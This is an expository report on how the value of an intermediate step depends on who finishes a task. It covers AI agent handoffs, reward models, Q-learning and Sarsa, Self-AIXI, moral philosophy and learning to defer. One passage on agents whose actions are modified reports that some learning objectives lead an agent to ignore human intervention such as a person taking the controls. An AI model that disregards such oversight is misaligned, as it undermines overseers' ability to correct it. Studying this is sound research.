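# How the value of an intermediate step depends on who finishes the task

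## What it means to value a step by who finishes

In tasks with several steps, the person who takes an early step is often not the one who finishes. A nurse begins a treatment that the night shift completes, or a programmer goes on leave in the middle of a repair. Work is now also handed over between AI systems. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) describes how users of coding tools start a job with a cheap model and switch to a stronger one when it struggles, or start with the stronger model and switch to the cheap one once the hard part seems over. In each case the value of the early step depends partly on who comes next, because a start that an expert can build on may leave a novice stuck.

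The finisher is the person or AI system that acts from a given point to the end of the task. Someone who works alone is their own finisher. When the finisher takes over unfinished work from someone else, that other party is the sender, and the transfer is a handoff. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how to make a sequence of decisions well, has exact terms for how the value of a step depends on the finisher.

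### States, steps and policies

Suppose a host has promised dinner for 8:00 but must leave the house at 6:15. She has time to start one dish, which somebody else will finish.

The state (s) is everything about the kitchen that affects what can still happen, including the ingredients, the pans in use, the heat of the oven and the time. A step, or action (a), is one thing a cook does in that state. A policy (π) is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In the theory, a finisher is identical to its policy. The final reward (R) is 1 if an edible dinner is on the table by eight and 0 if not, so the expected reward equals the probability of success.

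- The state value is the expected result when the finisher takes over in state s and makes every remaining choice: V^π(s) = E[R | s, then π].
- The continuation value is the expected result when somebody takes step a in state s and the finisher does the rest: Q^π(s, a) = E[R | s, a, then π].
- The optimal continuation value is the same quantity for a finisher who acts perfectly: Q*(s, a) = max over π of Q^π(s, a).
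- The advantage is the amount by which a step raises or lowers the finisher's expected result: A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s).

The state value is an average of continuation values, weighted by how likely the finisher is to choose each step: V^π(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q^π(s, a), summed over the available steps. A positive advantage therefore means that the step is better for this finisher than its own choices would be on average.

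The same terms apply to a language model that solves a mathematics problem line by line. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) define the state as the problem plus the lines written so far, the step as the next line, and the reward as 1 for a correct final answer. Writing a line leads to exactly one new state, so the advantage of a line is the finisher's chance of success after it minus the chance before it. They call this progress and use an example to distinguish it from the continuation value. One step starts from a promising state and lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while another starts from a poorer state and raises it by 0.20. A ranking by Q can still place the harmful step higher, because Q depends on the chance of success before the step as well as the change the step makes.

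Researchers usually cannot compute these expectations exactly, so they estimate them by having the finisher complete the task many times from the same point and averaging the results. Each completion is called a rollout.

### An expert, a novice and two dishes

The host can start a soufflé (step A) or a stew (step B). The soufflé takes forty minutes and needs good hands. The stew needs little attention, but the time is short and the meat may stay tough whoever watches it. These are invented chances of success:

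| Step | Expert finishes | Novice finishes |
|---|---|---|
| A: start the soufflé | 95% | 30% |
| B: start the stew | 85% | 70% |

The soufflé is better by 10 percentage points if an expert will finish the cooking, but the stew is better by 40 if a novice will. The kitchen and the two steps are the same in both cases, so the ranking changes only because of who finishes.

Calculating advantages also requires specifying how often each finisher would start each dish if left to choose. If the expert picks each dish half the time, the state value for the expert is 0.90. If the novice picks the stew three times in four, the state value for the novice is 0.60. Starting the soufflé then has an advantage of +0.05 for the expert and −0.30 for the novice.

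Often the host does not know who will come. If an expert turns up with probability p, the soufflé is the better choice when

0.95p + 0.30(1 − p) > 0.85p + 0.70(1 − p),

which reduces to 0.10p > 0.40(1 − p), and so to p > 0.80. The soufflé gains little with an expert and loses a lot with a novice, so the host should start it only if she is more than 80% sure of the expert. At even odds it succeeds 62.5% of the time and the stew 77.5%.

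The host also does better if she learns beforehand who is coming. At p = 0.80, either dish succeeds 82% of the time, but with this knowledge she can start the soufflé for the expert and the stew for the novice, and succeed 90% of the time. That 8-point gain is the largest possible with these numbers. The gain is zero when p is 0 or 1, because she already knows who is coming.

A perfect finisher does at least as well as the expert, so the table shows only that the optimal continuation value, Q*, is at least 0.95 for the soufflé and at least 0.85 for the stew. A perfect cook might find the pressure cooker and be certain to succeed with the stew. Q* might then rank the stew first, which would match the novice's ranking and reverse the expert's. Assuming a perfect finisher can therefore give a different ranking from assuming a good one, which matters because learning algorithms differ in which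 finisher they assume.

### Skill, information and cost

The novice's 30% could have more than one cause. Perhaps the novice cannot tell when a soufflé has set. Perhaps anyone could, but nobody mentioned that the oven runs hot. And the expert's 95% leaves out that experts charge for the evening. It helps to separate the finisher's skill from the inherited state, the information it has about what the sender did and why, and the cost of its time. The value of a handoff is then

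W(s, m, π) = b · P(success | s, m, π) − c(s, m, π).

Here m is the message passed on with the work. It can be empty, a short note, or the whole trajectory, meaning the record of reasoning, actions and observations up to that point. The factor b is what success is worth in the units of the cost c, and the policy π now depends on the message as well as on whatever the finisher can see of the state. An experimenter can measure the effect of skill by changing only the finisher, and the effect of information by changing only the message.

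KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, varied both who finished the task and what the finisher was told. They interrupted an AI model, Qwen, while it was repairing faults in real software, saved the files at 181 points, and had three models finish from each. Given the files and the task but no history, Qwen ended with a working repair in 46.4% of cases, Gemma in 42.5% and Devstral in 34.3%. These rates make the unfinished jobs look easier than they were, because in 61 of the 181 cases the saved files already contained a working repair and the finisher only had to avoid breaking it. With Qwen's full record, Devstral rose to 49.2% and Qwen to 52.5%, which narrowed the gap between them from about 12 points to about 3. Much of the apparent difference in skill therefore came from how well each model coped without the history.

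Models also differ in which parts of finishing a task they do well. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the same prior work, with a structured summary of it, and tested two abilities: finding the code relevant to an unsolved fault, and carrying on without dropping earlier commitments or repeating finished operations. Claude Sonnet 5 did best at finding code. GPT-5.4 came fourth at finding code but first at carrying on, while Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite came second at finding code and fifth at carrying on. GPT-5.4 may have had an advantage in the second test because it had drafted the candidate tasks and helped to screen them. Gemini's lower rank in that test does not depend on this possible advantage, and it suggests that which model is the better finisher depends on what work remains.

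Whether a model finishes a task can depend entirely on the information it has. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small text games with hidden rules. The same model reached the goal in 0.6% of attempts without a note and in 95.8% with a note of at most 300 characters that stated the rules. The gap is this large partly because Liu kept only games in which the model failed without the rules and succeeded with them. The result shows that a model can have all the skill a task requires and still fail because it lacks information, but not that this happens often. A smaller finding is perhaps more telling. Several notes that stated every rule still failed until Liu reworded them, so the value of a message depends on who reads it.

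An intermediate step can even lower the finisher's chance of success. Extra information can hurt actual models, although a perfect finisher would ignore an unhelpful record. Ganz and colleagues tested this by keeping the edited files and removing the first model's record. When a stronger GPT model took over from a weaker one, removing the record raised the success rate from 67.5% to 79.7%. When the weaker model took over from the stronger one, removing it lowered the success rate from 81.0% to 75.4%. A pair of Claude models showed the same reversal, with smaller differences.

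In the kitchen example, suppose a card on the oven door raises the novice's chance with the soufflé from 30% to 60% and changes nothing else. Choosing the soufflé over the other dish now loses only 10 points with a novice and still gains 10 with an expert. The host should now start it whenever the visitor is more likely to be an expert than a novice, so the card has lowered the required chance of an expert from 80% to 50%.

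Cost can change the ranking again. If the dinner is worth 200 euros to her, the expert charges 60 and the novice charges nothing, then the soufflé with the expert is worth 0.95 × 200 − 60 = 130 euros and the stew with the novice 0.70 × 200 = 140. Whether to call the expert at all is a separate decision about when to hand over. The message also affects how much effort the finisher needs. In the experiment by KC and Budathoki, Qwen's record cut Devstral's median effort from 175 logged actions and observations to 73. But reading the record costs money. For the Claude pair, Ganz and colleagues found that having the stronger model continue from the weaker one's full record cost 1.61 dollars per task in total and solved fewer tasks than having the stronger model work alone from the start, which cost 0.72 dollars.

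When a person finishes the task, much of the time goes to checking the model's work. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's comparison of models with professionals on their own kinds of work, recorded how long experts take to do each task and how long they take to review a model's attempt. According to OpenAI's announcement, frontier models work at roughly 100 times the experts' speed. When an expert reviews every output and redoes what fails, the speed-up from GPT-5 is between 1.12 and 1.39 times. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives an upper limit on the speed-up. If a task takes H minutes unaided, and a person using the tool spends P minutes giving instructions, L waiting and V checking, the speed-up cannot exceed H/(P + L + V), however good the model is. For GPT-5 with an expert reviewing every output, that limit is 3.6.

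A finisher can save time by checking less. Lijo imagines two analysts with the same flawed draft of a ninety-minute brief. One finds and fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes, while the other likes the draft and finishes in six. The second is the better finisher if we count only time. A fair comparison also needs a weight for the errors that get through, which is b in the formula. Lijo prefers to report the weight at which the decision flips. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it is worth using only if an error takes less than 18/0.03 = 600 minutes to fix later.

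### Correct, useful in principle, useful in fact

A "good" step may mean one that is correct, one that would help the best possible finisher (measured by Q*), or one that helps the finisher who will actually act (measured by Q^π). Correctness does not depend on who finishes the task.

For a line of reasoning, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. This definition works only until the first wrong step, because later steps build on that error and it is no longer clear what it would mean for them to be correct. The paper therefore labels whole beginnings of solutions rather than single steps. Continuation values still apply after an error, since one can always ask how often a given finisher recovers from that point. They also apply to steps that are neither true nor false, such as putting a stew on.

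Much of the confusion arises because the term "process reward model" is used in two ways. Such a model is trained to score each step of a solution, not only its final answer. A footnote in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some researchers mean a judge of correctness and others a predictor of eventual success. Training data often blur the two, because labelling steps by hand takes more work than generating rollouts, in which a model completes the solution from a given step. *SCAN* (2025) objects that labels from rollouts measure the potential of the model that completes the solution, and that this model makes mistakes. It can reach a right answer from a wrong step, or a wrong answer from a right one.

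Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how much the two questions differ. They trained one scorer on 860,000 examples labelled by rollouts and another on 264,000 labelled by people. The scorer trained on human labels was better at locating the first wrong step, scoring 56.5 to the other's 40.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect. The scorer trained on rollouts was slightly better at picking a solution with the right final answer out of eight, succeeding 65.9% of the time to the other's 64.9%. Each scorer did better than the other on the task closer to what its labels measure, but the second difference is small, and a simple majority vote among the eight answers beat both scorers.

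A step can be correct but useless. Setlur and colleagues give the example of restating the problem, which has zero advantage because a capable finisher succeeds as often before it as after. They also argue that a model may need to write simple, repetitive or even incorrect lines on the way to an answer. A step's measured advantage depends on the finisher as well as the step. If the finisher succeeds from everywhere or always fails, almost every step has an advantage near zero, whether it is good or bad.

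The difference between a step's usefulness in principle and in practice is clearest in chess, where perfect play includes a perfect opponent. The ending of king, rook and bishop against king and rook is in general a draw with best play on both sides, but the defence is hard, and the grandmaster Keith Arkell has reportedly won it 27 times out of 27. Heading for that ending from an equal position gains nothing if both sides play perfectly, but it was close to a winning plan for Arkell against the opponents he actually met.

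Evidence about real finishers comes from experiments, studies of people who take over from machines, and the records of public code repositories. In the experiments, language models complete one another's reasoning, chess engines share a game with weaker partners, and coding agents resume interrupted jobs. An experimenter can keep the unfinished task the same and change the finisher. Repository records cover far more real work, but they show each job only with the finisher who took it, and that person may have picked the easy ones.

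## What theory says about which finisher to assume

A sender who ranks steps by their continuation values has to assume who will finish the task, and may be wrong. Simple algebra gives an upper limit on the value lost to such a mistake, for any task.

### The cost of assuming the wrong finisher

Let σ be the policy of the finisher whom the sender assumes, and π the policy of the one who actually takes over. In state s the sender picks a_σ, the step with the highest continuation value for σ. The best step for π is a_π. Let ε be the largest gap between the two finishers' continuation values over all available steps:

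ε = max over a of |Q^σ(s, a) − Q^π(s, a)|.

Then

Q^π(s, a_π) ≤ Q^σ(s, a_π) + ε ≤ Q^σ(s, a_σ) + ε ≤ Q^π(s, a_σ) + 2ε.

The middle inequality holds because a_σ is the best step for σ, and the other two follow from the definition of ε. Together, they imply that the sender loses at most 2ε, and the loss can be that large. Suppose the real finisher would succeed 60% of the time after one step and 40% after another, while the assumed finisher would succeed half the time after either. The two finishers' success rates differ by 10 points after either step, so ε is 10 points. The sender has no reason to prefer the better step, and picking the worse one lowers the real finisher's success rate by 20 points.

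A large gap can also be harmless. If σ is better than π by the same amount c after every step, then Q^σ = Q^π + c, both finishers rank the steps identically, and the sender loses nothing however large c is. The ranking also survives if π succeeds exactly half as often as σ after every step. Harm comes from gaps that differ between steps. Writing D(a) for Q^σ(s, a) − Q^π(s, a), the exact loss is

[D(a_σ) − D(a_π)] − [Q^σ(s, a_σ) − Q^σ(s, a_π)].

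The first bracket is how much more the assumed finisher's extra skill helps after the chosen step than after the right one. The second is how strongly the assumed finisher prefers the chosen step. For a host who plans for the expert and gets the novice, the brackets are 50 and 10 points, and their difference is the 40-point loss found earlier. The cruder bound of 2ε would be 130 points, which is uninformative because a chance of success cannot fall by more than 100 points.

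Planning for a finisher much more skilled than the real one can be safe if the extra skill adds about the same value after every step. The risk is choosing a step that only a skilled finisher can exploit. If a step's value with the assumed finisher exceeds that of every alternative by more than the difference in value between the two finishers varies across steps, that step is also the best one for the real finisher.

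### Whole sequences of steps

The bound covers one choice followed by a handoff. Most tasks need many choices, and each one changes the situations in which the later ones arise. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an exact result for whole sequences, which researchers now call the performance difference lemma. For a task with a fixed number of steps H, it takes the simple form that Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, sets as an exercise:

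V^π(s₀) − V^σ(s₀) = Σ E_π[A^σ(s_t, a_t)], summed over t = 0, …, H − 1.

The left side is the difference between what π and σ would achieve from the same starting point. On the right side, π takes every step, and σ only supplies the values used to score those steps.

Suppose a junior programmer fixes a certain fault 60% of the time. If a senior colleague takes the first of two steps, the junior then succeeds 70% of the time. If the senior takes both steps, the repair works 85% of the time. By the junior's values, the two steps have advantages of +0.10 and +0.15, which add up to the 0.25 by which the senior beats the junior. The 70% in the middle cancels out, and the proof consists of showing that every such sum cancels in the same way.

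For tasks with no fixed end, theorists weight a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The sum then becomes 1/(1 − γ) times the average advantage over the states that π visits, with earlier visits counting for more.

Unlike the one-step bound, the lemma guarantees that someone who always picks the best step by σ's values does at least as well as σ would have done, even though σ never acts. None of their steps has a negative advantage, so the sum cannot be negative. The guarantee holds only if the same person keeps choosing this way until the end, so it does not cover a sender who takes one step that is good for σ and then hands over to somebody weaker.

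The guarantee also depends on exact values, and errors can build up. Under an older bound that Kakade and Langford cite, someone who chooses every step using estimates of σ's state values that are off by up to ε may do worse than σ by as much as 2γε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this is 198ε, compared with 2ε for a single choice. The errors may come from too few rollouts or from rollouts by the wrong finisher.

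Kakade and Langford also identified a problem they call measure mismatch. The lemma averages advantages over the states that the new policy visits, but a learner normally has data only from the states that its current policy visits. The current policy may look nearly unbeatable in those states and still be far from optimal, because an optimal policy would visit others. They proposed starting practice runs from a wider range of states and changing the policy gradually, by mixing a small share α of the new policy into the old one. The gain then grows in proportion to α, while the penalty for reaching unfamiliar states grows roughly with α², so a small enough change always helps if the new policy's average advantage is positive. This suggests that values measured with one finisher remain a fair guide to another who rarely acts differently.

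### Learning on the edge of a cliff

A single term in a learning algorithm's update rule determines which finisher the algorithm assumes. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook, compares two such algorithms on a small grid. The learner starts in one bottom corner and has to reach the other, and a cliff runs along the bottom edge between them. The learner loses 1 point for every move. If it steps off the cliff, it loses 100 points and returns to the start. It usually makes the move with the highest estimated value, but with probability 0.1 it moves at random so that it keeps learning about the other moves.

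After each move from state s to state s′ with reward r, both algorithms shift their estimate Q(s, a) a little towards a target:

- Q-learning uses the target r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).
- Sarsa uses the target r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the move the learner actually makes next.

The maximum in Q-learning's target corresponds to a finisher who makes the best move every time from s′ onwards, so the estimates approach Q*. Sarsa's target instead uses the next action the learner actually takes, so it corresponds to a finisher who behaves as the learner currently does, including its random moves.

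Q-learning learns the values of the shortest route, which runs along the cliff edge. Sarsa learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning scores worse during training because the learner keeps falling off. On a square next to the cliff, the learner moves randomly one time in ten, and a random move points at the cliff one time in four, so each move there has a 2.5% chance of a fall. The expected penalty is 2.5 points, more than twice the penalty for an ordinary move. Along ten such squares, the chance of at least one fall is about 22%. Walking one row higher takes two extra moves.

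Both algorithms are correct, but for different finishers. The edge is the best route for a finisher who never moves at random, and the upper route is better for one who does so one time in ten. Sutton and Barto add that if the share of random moves shrank gradually to zero, both algorithms would end up on the edge, since the two finishers would then be the same.

### When the chosen action is not the one that happens

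On the cliff, the learner produces its own slips. In other cases, something outside the learner changes its actions: a worn motor, a safety filter, or a person who takes the controls. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the standard model of reinforcement learning to cover all of these. They add a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the learner's policy is π. They call the policy the learner chooses the virtual policy and the one that takes effect, written π̇, the empirical policy. P_A may depend on the whole policy, not only on the action chosen at the moment.

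Several ways of stating the learner's goal are equivalent in the ordinary model, but not once actions can change. Three of the four objectives that Langlois and Everitt compare set Q(s, a) equal to the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of what follows, and have the learner pick the action with the highest Q. They differ in who acts next. For example, a boat whose steering works backwards might have to turn right to reach the harbour.

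| Objective | Value of what follows | Finisher assumed | What the boat's pilot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality | max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) | A perfect one, whose choices all take effect | Turns the wheel right and expects no trouble later |
| Virtual policy value | Q(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from π | The learner, with its choices taking effect | The same |
| Empirical policy value | Q(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from π̇ | The learner, with its later choices modified | Turns the wheel right, but prefers routes with few turns ahead |
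| Reward maximisation | None: compares the total reward of whole policies | The learner, with every choice modified, including this one | Turns the wheel left |

Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning, which is based on Bellman optimality, converges to the optimal values of the task without action modifications, provided every action takes effect in every state infinitely often. That condition can fail because a modification may prevent an action from ever taking effect, however often the learner tries it.

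The virtual policy objective assumes that the learner's current policy, rather than a perfect one, will finish the task. But the learner keeps switching to the actions it values most, and only an optimal policy for the unmodified task is stable under this process. Both objectives therefore lead to such a policy. Whether an algorithm adapts to modified actions depends on which next action enters its update, because that action represents the assumed finisher. This finding corrected an earlier guess by Jan Leike and colleagues, who had observed that Sarsa adapts to modified actions while Q-learning ignores them. They suspected that the difference lay in whether an algorithm evaluates the policy it is following, but Virtual Sarsa evaluates the policy it is following and still ignores modifications.

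A more basic problem with the empirical objective is that its equations may have no solution. In Langlois and Everitt's counterexample, one action is replaced by another only if the policy chooses the first with certainty. The same kind of replacement causes the problem in an invented game where each round's points count half as much as the previous round's. The player can stop and collect 2 points, work and collect 1.5, or wait and collect none. The game continues after working or waiting. Whenever the policy is certain to work, a referee makes the player wait instead.

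- If the plan is always to work, the player will in fact wait for ever from the next round on. Working now is then worth 1.5, so stopping is better.
- If the plan is to stop, working once and stopping in the next round is worth 1.5 + ½ × 2 = 2.5, so working is better.
- A random mixture of the two would need them to be equally good. Both would then be worth 2, and so would the next round. But working would be worth 1.5 + ½ × 2 = 2.5, which is a contradiction.

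Waiting is always 1.5 points worse than working, so no plan is best by the values it creates. Langlois and Everitt show that if a solution does exist, the empirical version of Sarsa finds it under similar conditions on exploration.

They also trained the algorithms on a small grid containing a bottle of whisky. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards most of the learner's moves are random and tend to lead away from the goal. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned to drink, because both assume a sober agent will finish the task. Empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which searches for the policy with the highest total reward, learned to avoid the bottle. More generally, for agents under supervision, an objective that leads a learner to ignore outside intervention also leads it to ignore damage to its own abilities.

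Whether a slip is recorded as the finisher's action or as an effect of the environment is partly the experimenter's choice, and that choice changes what the algorithm learns. If the records showed the move that the drunken learner had chosen, and treated the stumble as an effect of the environment, Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky as well. This works only when the modification depends on what the learner chose in that state, not when it depends on the policy as a whole.

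### Making the finisher an input

Each of these objectives fixes a finisher before learning begins. An ordinary estimate of Q^π applies to a single policy and goes out of date when that policy changes. A policy-conditioned value function, Q(s, a, π), instead takes a description of the finisher's policy as an input, along with the state and the step, and predicts the result for that policy. With a reliable one, a sender could predict how a step would turn out for several possible finishers and weight each prediction by how likely that finisher is to take over.

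Describing the policy is difficult because a neural network may have a very large number of parameters. Some researchers use the parameters themselves as input, while others use the actions the policy would take in a set of test situations.

Early versions worked mainly on simple control problems. *Massively Scaling Explicit Policy-conditioned Value Functions* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2025) applied the idea to a harder one, making a simulated four-legged robot walk at two metres per second. Bohlinger and Peters ran 4,096 simulations in parallel, each with a slightly different policy, and got results competitive with two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC. With fewer than 2,048 simulations, training struggled to reach a quarter of the maximum score. Describing each policy to the value function by its raw parameters worked better than describing it by its actions in 200 test situations. The function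 predicts the result of a whole run from its start, so it can be used to compare finishers but not to determine which intermediate step suits each one.

The version in *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2025) does take the state and the step as inputs. On each of eight tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids, its average score matched or beat that of the best of several tuned alternatives. It is unclear how much the policy input contributed, because the method also differs from the alternatives in other ways, including how much computation it used for learning values. Bai and colleagues say that their main experiments do not separate the causes. Unlike Bohlinger and Peters, they described each policy by its behaviour in test situations, including the internal activity of its network.

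Both projects trained on closely similar policies. The first used randomly altered copies of one policy, and the second used a group of policies learning the same task side by side. Neither tested whether the function can predict how a very different finisher would do, such as a person taking over from a program. At present, these functions mainly help a learner keep up with changes in its own policy.

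### When the finisher is one's own later self

When a learner keeps changing, a later version of it finishes the work it starts. Two idealised agents treat that later version in opposite ways.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an agent that begins with a prior probability for every environment in a very large class, typically all computable ones, and updates these probabilities with experience. If ξ is the resulting mixture of environments and h is the history so far, AIXI takes the action a with the highest Q*_ξ(h, a), the expected result if every later choice is also optimal given ξ. AIXI is right to assume optimal later choices, because it will make them by the same rule. But finding those choices takes an exhaustive search through possible futures, and no computer can run AIXI exactly.

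*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an alternative called Self-AIXI. It keeps a second mixture, ζ, over policies that might describe its own behaviour, and updates ζ as it observes its own actions. It then takes the action with the highest Q^ζ_ξ(h, a), the expected result if its later self behaves as predicted. This value is an average over possible policies as well as possible environments, just as a host who does not know which cook will come averages over cooks. Self-AIXI improves on its predicted behaviour one step at a time and includes each improved step in its next prediction, so it never has to work out an optimal future.

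Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's. Roughly, if the agent's true policy is among those it considers, its predictions about itself become accurate. The best single step is then hardly better than the predicted one, because the agent was going to take the best step anyway. A policy that no single change can improve much should be close to optimal, provided the agent is also what they call "sensible off-policy". This condition limits how much worse the agent may be than the optimum after actions it does not normally take. They conjecture that the condition holds except in exotic cases.

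*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that Self-AIXI does not always converge to AIXI, and that planning any fixed number of steps ahead does not fix the problem. An invented example shows how an agent can get stuck. A project pays 10 points if the agent works on it for two days running, and each day of idling pays 1. The agent has always idled, so it predicts that it would idle tomorrow whatever it did today. It therefore expects 0 + 1 points from working today and 1 + 1 from idling, so it idles. The prediction is false, because after one day of work the agent would choose between 10 points for working again and 1 for idling, and would keep working. But it learns about itself only from what it does, and it never works the first day, so it never corrects the prediction.

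Occasional random actions break this trap, because sooner or later the agent works for a day by accident and sees itself finish the job. Kim and Lee (2026) regard the condition as ad hoc. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, they prove without it that a version of Self-AIXI with random exploration comes as close to optimal as one likes in the long run. Their proof still requires the agent's own behaviour to be among the possibilities it considers. This requirement is circular because the behaviour depends on the agent's predictions, and a related circularity can leave the empirical policy equations without a solution. The known way around the circularity uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle answers at random when any definite answer would make itself false.

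These results concern the very long run and agents that nobody can build. But Catt and colleagues also compared rough computable versions of the two agents in five small environments. The self-predicting one did better in three and equally well in two. This is weak evidence about the general case, but it shows that an agent with limited computation can do as well by predicting its later self as by searching for what an ideal later self would do.

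### Professor Procrastinate

People may plan more like Self-AIXI than like AIXI. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) remarks that we make plans without knowing which strategy we will ultimately follow. Moral philosophers have long debated the case where someone does know they will follow a bad strategy.

Holly Goldman introduced the standard example in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave it a well-known form in 1986. Professor Procrastinate receives an invitation to review a book. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. The second best is that he declines and someone else writes it. The worst is that he accepts and never writes it. He is able to write the review, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off. Should he accept? PhilPapers' *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* gives the general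 pattern, in which doing something well is best, leaving it alone is second best, doing it badly is worst, and the person would do it badly.

Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 6 and 0. Accepting has a continuation value of 10 if the professor then acts optimally, but 0 if he acts as he actually will. Declining is worth 6 either way. Possibilists hold that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him over his life. Actualists hold that he ought to decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome. In effect, possibilists rank the two steps by Q* and actualists by Q^π, where π is the professor's own future conduct. They may agree completely about what he can do and what he will do, but they disagree about which of these facts determine his obligation.

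The main objection to possibilism is that someone who acts on the obligation it assigns may bring about the worst outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) points out that, under possibilism, the professor ought to accept however terrible the consequences of leaving the review unwritten. Possibilists reply that he has two obligations. He ought, without qualification, to accept and write, but given that he will not write, he ought to decline. This reply is coherent, but it implies that the unqualified obligation is a poor guide for someone deciding whether to accept.

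Actualism has the opposite problem, since it seems to excuse people because of their own faults. The professor escapes a duty merely by being disposed to neglect it. Or suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could kill nobody on either day. The simple actualist rule implies that he ought to kill one person today. Actualists reply that ignoring what he would do tomorrow is even worse, because killing nobody today is also the first step of the worst course he could take.

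Possibilism can also be too lenient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who could give money to charity tomorrow whether he spends tonight playing video games or reading about poverty, but who will in fact give only if he reads. Either choice can be part of a best possible course of action, so possibilism permits the games. In this report's terms, the two steps have the same optimal continuation value and differ only in what he will actually do afterwards.

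The two camps disagree only when the sender and the finisher are the same person. Suppose the professor asks a friend for advice, and the friend knows that he will never write the review. Possibilists such as Fred Feldman and Erik Carlson accept that the friend should tell him to decline, even though they think this advice misstates his duty. The friend must do the best they can, and they cannot control the professor's procrastination. Both camps therefore agree that someone who cannot control the finisher should plan for what the finisher will actually do.

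Several views try to find a middle position between them. Jackson and Pargetter hold that what someone ought to do depends on which set of options is being considered. The professor ought to accept and write if the options are whole courses of action, but he ought to decline if they are the replies he can send today. Jackson and Pargetter must therefore reject the principle that anyone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. Critics also object that the professor still does not know which reply to send.

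Securitists, including Douglas Portmore, count a course of action as an option only if the person can now make sure of it. If the professor would write the review as long as he firmly resolved to today, then accepting and writing is an option, and he ought to take it. If he would put the review off whatever he resolved today, his later failure counts as a fixed fact, and he ought to decline.

Another of Goldman's examples shows why some such line is necessary. Jones is driving behind a slow lorry in a tunnel where changing lanes is forbidden, but she is going to change lanes anyway, without accelerating. Given that she will change lanes, she ought to accelerate, because that would disrupt traffic less. Given that she will not accelerate, she ought to stay in her lane. But if she followed both pieces of advice, she would accelerate in her lane and hit the lorry. The mistake is to treat a choice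 she is making now as though another finisher controlled it.

All these views assume there is a definite fact about what the professor would do. *Probabilism* drops that assumption and argues that treating the future as open can accommodate the intuitions on both sides. With the invented values, if he would write the review with probability p, accepting has an expected value of 10p and beats declining when p is above 0.6. Someone unsure about their own resolve faces the same calculation as a sender unsure about who will take over. Securitism sensibly adds that p should already reflect whatever the person can do today to raise it.

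### What theory leaves to measurement

None of this shows how large the gaps between finishers are in practice. The bound of 2ε holds whether ε is 0.01 or 1. Sutton and Barto's cliff example was designed to make two finishers disagree, and the professor's bad habits are assumed. In real work, a stronger finisher might do better by a similar amount after almost every step, and a sender could then safely ignore who comes next. Or the advantage might come mostly from a few steps that only a strong finisher can use.

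In the analysis, the ranking of steps depends on how the gap between two finishers' success rates differs from one step to another. A single comparison of the finishers gives only the average gap. To estimate how the gap differs between two steps, an experimenter needs four sets of rollouts from the same saved state, one for each pairing of step and finisher. If success rates are near one half, 100 rollouts per set give each rate a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the difference between the two gaps a standard error of about 10. Halving that error takes 400 rollouts per set, or 1,600 for a single pair of steps. Deciding when to hand a task over requires a related comparison between continuing and letting someone else take the next step.

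## When to hand the task over

A system that shares a task with a person must repeatedly choose whether to act or let the person act. Researchers call letting the person act "deferral", and they call the study of how systems can learn from data when to do this "learning to defer". The field began with single decisions, such as labelling one X-ray, where the only question is who is more likely to be right. In a longer task, whoever acts next also determines the state of the work that the finisher takes over.

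### Single decisions

David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed learning to defer in 2017, and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put it in a more general form. A classifier h predicts a label from an input x. A second function, the rejector r, decides who answers: the classifier if r(x) = 0 and the expert if r(x) = 1. If y is the correct label and m is the expert's answer, the combined loss is

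L(h, r) = E[ℓ(x, y, h(x)) · 1{r(x) = 0} + ℓ_exp(x, y, m) · 1{r(x) = 1}].

The term 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so each case counts only the loss of whoever answered it. The expert's loss, ℓ_exp, can include a fee for the expert's time.

If every mistake carries a penalty of 1 and consulting the expert carries none, the system should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right about the case. An older method, rejection learning, applies a fixed penalty c to each case the classifier declines, so the classifier answers when it is at least 1 − c sure, regardless of who takes the declined cases.

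The classifier should also learn to specialise where the expert is weak, even if this makes it less accurate on its own. Suppose that 60% of a clinic's scans are of type A and 40% are of type B. A simple classifier can be either 75% accurate on both types, or 95% accurate on B and 50% on A. Working alone, the first version gets 75% of all scans right and the second gets 68%. But if a radiologist who is always right about type A takes all of those scans, the team gets 90% right with the first version and 98% with the second.

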